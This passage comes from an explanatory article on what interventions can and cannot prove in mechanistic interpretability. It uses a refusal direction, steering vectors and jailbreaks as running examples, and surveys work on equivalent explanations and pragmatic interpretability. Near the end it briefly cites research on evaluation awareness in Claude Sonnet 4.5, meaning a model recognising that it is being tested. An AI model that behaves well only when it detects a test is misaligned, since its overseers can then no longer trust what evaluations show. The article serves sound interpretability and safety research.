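Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to know (the estimand), the interventions that would reveal it, and the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well (the equivalence class). In the refusal example from the first section, let d be a direction that separates the prompts a chat model refuses from those it answers. The rung determines what a researcher may conclude about d.

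1. **Association.** The quantity is how well d·h predicts refusal. If a probe along d is right 95% of the time, the researcher can say that refusal is readable at this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model uses d.
2. **Intervention.** The quantity is the change in the refusal rate after adding αd, averaged over a stated set of prompts. If the rate rises from 20% to 90%, steering along d causes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't follow that d is the model's refusal mechanism, or that steering would still work on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.
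3. **Counterfactual.** The quantity is whether the model would have refused one particular request if its activation had been different. A yes applies to that run only.

Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals has three steps: infer the unobserved conditions behind the actual run, make the change, and recompute the outcome with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second step, because the other two require a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. Rerunning the prompt mostly supplies those two steps when the change is to the activation itself, but not when it is to a concept, such as whether the model recognised the request as harmful.

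The equivalence class depends on which experiments are possible. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near them. Likewise, if two directions raise the refusal rate equally in every experiment, the evidence supports both. This ambiguity may not matter for every purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering needs only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying individual coordinates.

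### Proper and ambiguous interventions

Philosophers have tried to define which manipulations reveal causes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2023), James Woodward gives four conditions for an intervention that tests whether X causes Y:

1. The intervention alone determines X, so X's usual causes no longer affect it.
2. The intervention does not directly affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
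3. Nothing that causes the intervention also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. The intervention leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from X to Y.

A placebo effect violates the second condition. Patients who take a useless drug may recover because they received treatment, so giving them the drug changes the outcome even though the drug itself does nothing. An experimenter violates the third condition by looking up the atmospheric pressure and setting a barometer's dial to match it. The dial will still predict storms, although moving it does not cause them.

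Interchange and ablation along d satisfy the first condition for the variable d·h. Steering does not, because it is a soft intervention, but comparing runs of the same prompt with and without the push isolates the push's effect. Running every prompt both ways also avoids the barometer problem, which would arise if researchers steered only the prompts that the model was already likely to refuse. The second and fourth conditions are much harder to meet when X is a concept instead of a coordinate. An interchange that works through a normally dormant pathway resembles a placebo, because it changes the output without acting through the concept.

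In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines identify a further problem with variables that combine several others. In their hypothetical example, total cholesterol consists of HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
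| High | High | High | 30% |

In Spirtes and Scheines's example population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently, so the overall chance of heart disease is 48%. Setting total cholesterol to medium could lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on the method. They call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial of one drug would produce a single answer, but it would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on heart disease.

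Some effects remain determinate. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching medium cholesterol lead to a 30% chance of heart disease, though the choice between them still affects the risk of another disease that depends on HDL alone.

Adding a vector that moves several concepts creates the same ambiguity. Suppose an activation contains p, how harmful the request seems, and q, how unsure the model is of the facts. A probe for "caution" reads p + q. The refusal score is 3p − q, because an unsure model tends to ask a question instead of refusing. Three vectors raise caution by the same amount:

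| Change in p | Change in q | Change in caution | Change in refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each vector changes the activation in a definite way, but "raising caution" does not specify which way. Testing several vectors for the same concept could reveal this problem, whereas testing one vector on more prompts would not. For example, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers each moral concept both with a single vector for the whole concept and with a sum of selected sparse autoencoder directions. If the two vectors have different effects, the concept's name is too vague to predict what steering will do.

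Whether a vector that moves three concepts counts as an intervention on each of them depends on the rule for translating actions into interventions, as *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows. Under one rule, any action that counts as an intervention on a set of variables also counts as an intervention on every smaller set within it. Under another, which favours the simplest action, it may not count as an intervention on a smaller set, because a simpler action could change that set alone.

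### Conditions for a causal claim

These requirements and the failures in earlier sections suggest seven conditions for claiming that a direction represents a concept and that the model uses it to produce an output.

| Condition | Test | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The effect exceeds that of matched random directions | Push along random directions that disturb the model equally | Mistaking general disturbance for the effect of a concept |
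| The effect is specific | Measure outputs that the concept should not affect | Attributing to one concept the effect of another |
| The direction is both sufficient and necessary | Insert its value where the behaviour is absent, and remove it where the behaviour is present | Treating one possible route as the only one |
| The effect depends on the dose | Try several doses in both directions | Relying on a single dose that works by accident |
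| The effect transfers to new inputs | Change the wording, topic and answer format | Treating a local effect as a general one |
| The result is stable | Find the direction again using other data or another random start | Naming an accident of the sample |
| Rival explanations fail | Intervene where the rivals predict different outcomes | Accepting the first explanation that fits |

Specificity also depends on the texts that researchers use to find the direction. Joshi and colleagues point out that if the honest texts in a dataset are also more formal, "honesty" and "formality" describe the direction equally well. Researchers can separate honesty from formality only with texts in which one changes without the other.

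Trying several doses also makes a null result more informative. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) steers along probe directions in models of several sizes and at several stages of training. Moving along a linear probe's direction is the shortest way to change its reading, so this push should be the most likely to have an effect. Where it had none, the response stayed flat at every dose tested, so the pushes were probably not just too weak. The paper presents these results as evidence against assuming that a direction good for reading is also good for steering, but not as proof that steering is impossible.

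Researchers may also use dose response to choose where to intervene, as *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* does when selecting a layer. They then need new prompts to confirm the effect, because the best of many layers may look good by chance.

Transfer fails often enough to make that test important. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and steering vectors whose strength is wrong for unfamiliar inputs.

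A direction that changes when researchers estimate it again may still be meaningful. If a concept occupies a two-dimensional subspace, one dataset may vary mostly along the first dimension and another mostly along the second. Probes trained on the two datasets will find different directions, each capturing part of the concept. Researchers therefore learn more by comparing the subspaces and the effects of the interventions than by comparing the directions alone.

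### Necessity, redundancy and self-repair

If inserting a direction's value makes a model refuse, the direction is sufficient for refusal in that setting, though other directions may be too. To test whether the direction is necessary, researchers remove it from runs in which the model refuses. The model may still refuse for at least three reasons. It may not use the direction, it may have a redundant copy of the information, or later parts of the network may compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect after finding that ablating one attention layer could cause another to take over part of its role.

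Two small networks show the difference. In the first, A and B are both 4, and the output is max(A, B). In the second, A is 4, a later component computes B = 4 − A, and the output is A + B.

| Intervention | Output with redundancy | Output with self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Ablate A | 4 | 4 |
| Ablate A and hold B at its normal value | 4 | 0 |
| Ablate A and B | 0 | 0 |

Ablating A alone makes A look irrelevant in both networks, even though A normally produces the entire output of the second. Ablating A while holding B at its normal value of 0 reveals A's role there. This does not help in the first network, which works like the OR gate described earlier, because B is already active at its normal value.

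Whether A is necessary in the second network therefore depends on whether B is allowed to respond. Joshi and colleagues likewise say that a claim of necessity must specify what is held fixed. Holding B fixed measures what A contributes to the normal computation. Letting B respond measures the effect of removing A from a working model, which is what a developer needs to know when trying to remove a dangerous behaviour.

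### When many explanations fit

Thousands of competing explanations can remain even after a result passes strict tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations for networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A".

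They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. In a separate search, they started with two algorithms and used interchange interventions to find groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

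As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that the researchers added, so it places few constraints on an explanation. More demanding tasks may rule out more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem is not limited to XOR. Nobody can run such an exhaustive count on a language model.

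These results go beyond the theorem that an unrestricted nonlinear map can match any algorithm to any network, because the matches use simple assignments of neurons to binary values. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation and calls for additional criteria. It also argues that causal abstraction gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it cannot show that one incomplete explanation is better than another.

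A convincing label is even weaker evidence. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model described the texts that activate each of 100 latents per autoencoder. The researchers scored each description by how well a language model could use it to recognise correctly marked examples.

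In many settings, especially in the larger models, random and trained networks scored similarly. Scores were near chance in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so the test could detect a lack of structure. A random network can preserve patterns that are already in the text, so a description of those patterns can be accurate even though the network has learned nothing.

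However, latents in trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in random networks mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing results with random networks routinely and measuring how abstract the latents are.

### Choosing interventions that separate rivals

More data from ordinary inputs cannot separate explanations that agree on all ordinary inputs. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, choose interventions on which the rivals disagree:

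1. List the causal models that fit the observations.
2. Find an intervention for which at least two of them predict different results.
3. Perform it on the real system and discard every model that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until the remaining models agree about every permitted intervention up to a chosen cost.

If the true model was on the original list, all the remaining models correctly predict the result of every permitted intervention within that limit, so these experiments can't tell them apart, even though they may describe different mechanisms. If each intervention gives a yes-or-no result, separating 1,000 distinguishable groups of models takes at least 10 interventions in the worst case.

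Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink was correlated with the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers disagreed with the shape-based labels 26% of the time. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per picture to establish what a network responded to.

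The guarantee fails if the true model is missing from the list. Some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate model relied on, and the procedure could certify a wrong answer without warning. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates. Random interventions can therefore help reveal that every candidate is wrong, even though targeted ones are efficient for choosing among known explanations.

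### Whether usefulness is enough

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs unique causal explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on safety problems. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a larger goal. The paper recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and steering, and developing more complex ones only when those fail. It also supports some curiosity-driven research, but advises limiting the time spent on it and using a proxy task to check the results.

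In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites the work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, discussed in the previous section, as an influential example. The work's results were useful before release, even though they did not establish that awareness of the tests had caused the good behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues also think it reasonable to accept several incompatible explanations if each one predicts and controls the model well enough for its purpose. They add that a unique explanation may be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

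Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that stopped working when the data changed. A theory of what the evidence can identify would help predict such failures by specifying which assumptions to check.

This reply is strongest when nobody can test the real goal in advance, as with a model's behaviour in situations its developers have not foreseen. It is weaker when the proxy closely resembles the intended use, because researchers can then directly measure the success they care about. The theory's assumptions may also be impossible to check in a real model. A developer who only wants a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests more often could reasonably use a steering vector that works on varied new prompts and has few side effects.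 To conclude that the chatbot refuses because it detects danger, the developer would also need to rule out the possibility that the vector causes refusal by changing other concepts or through some other route.
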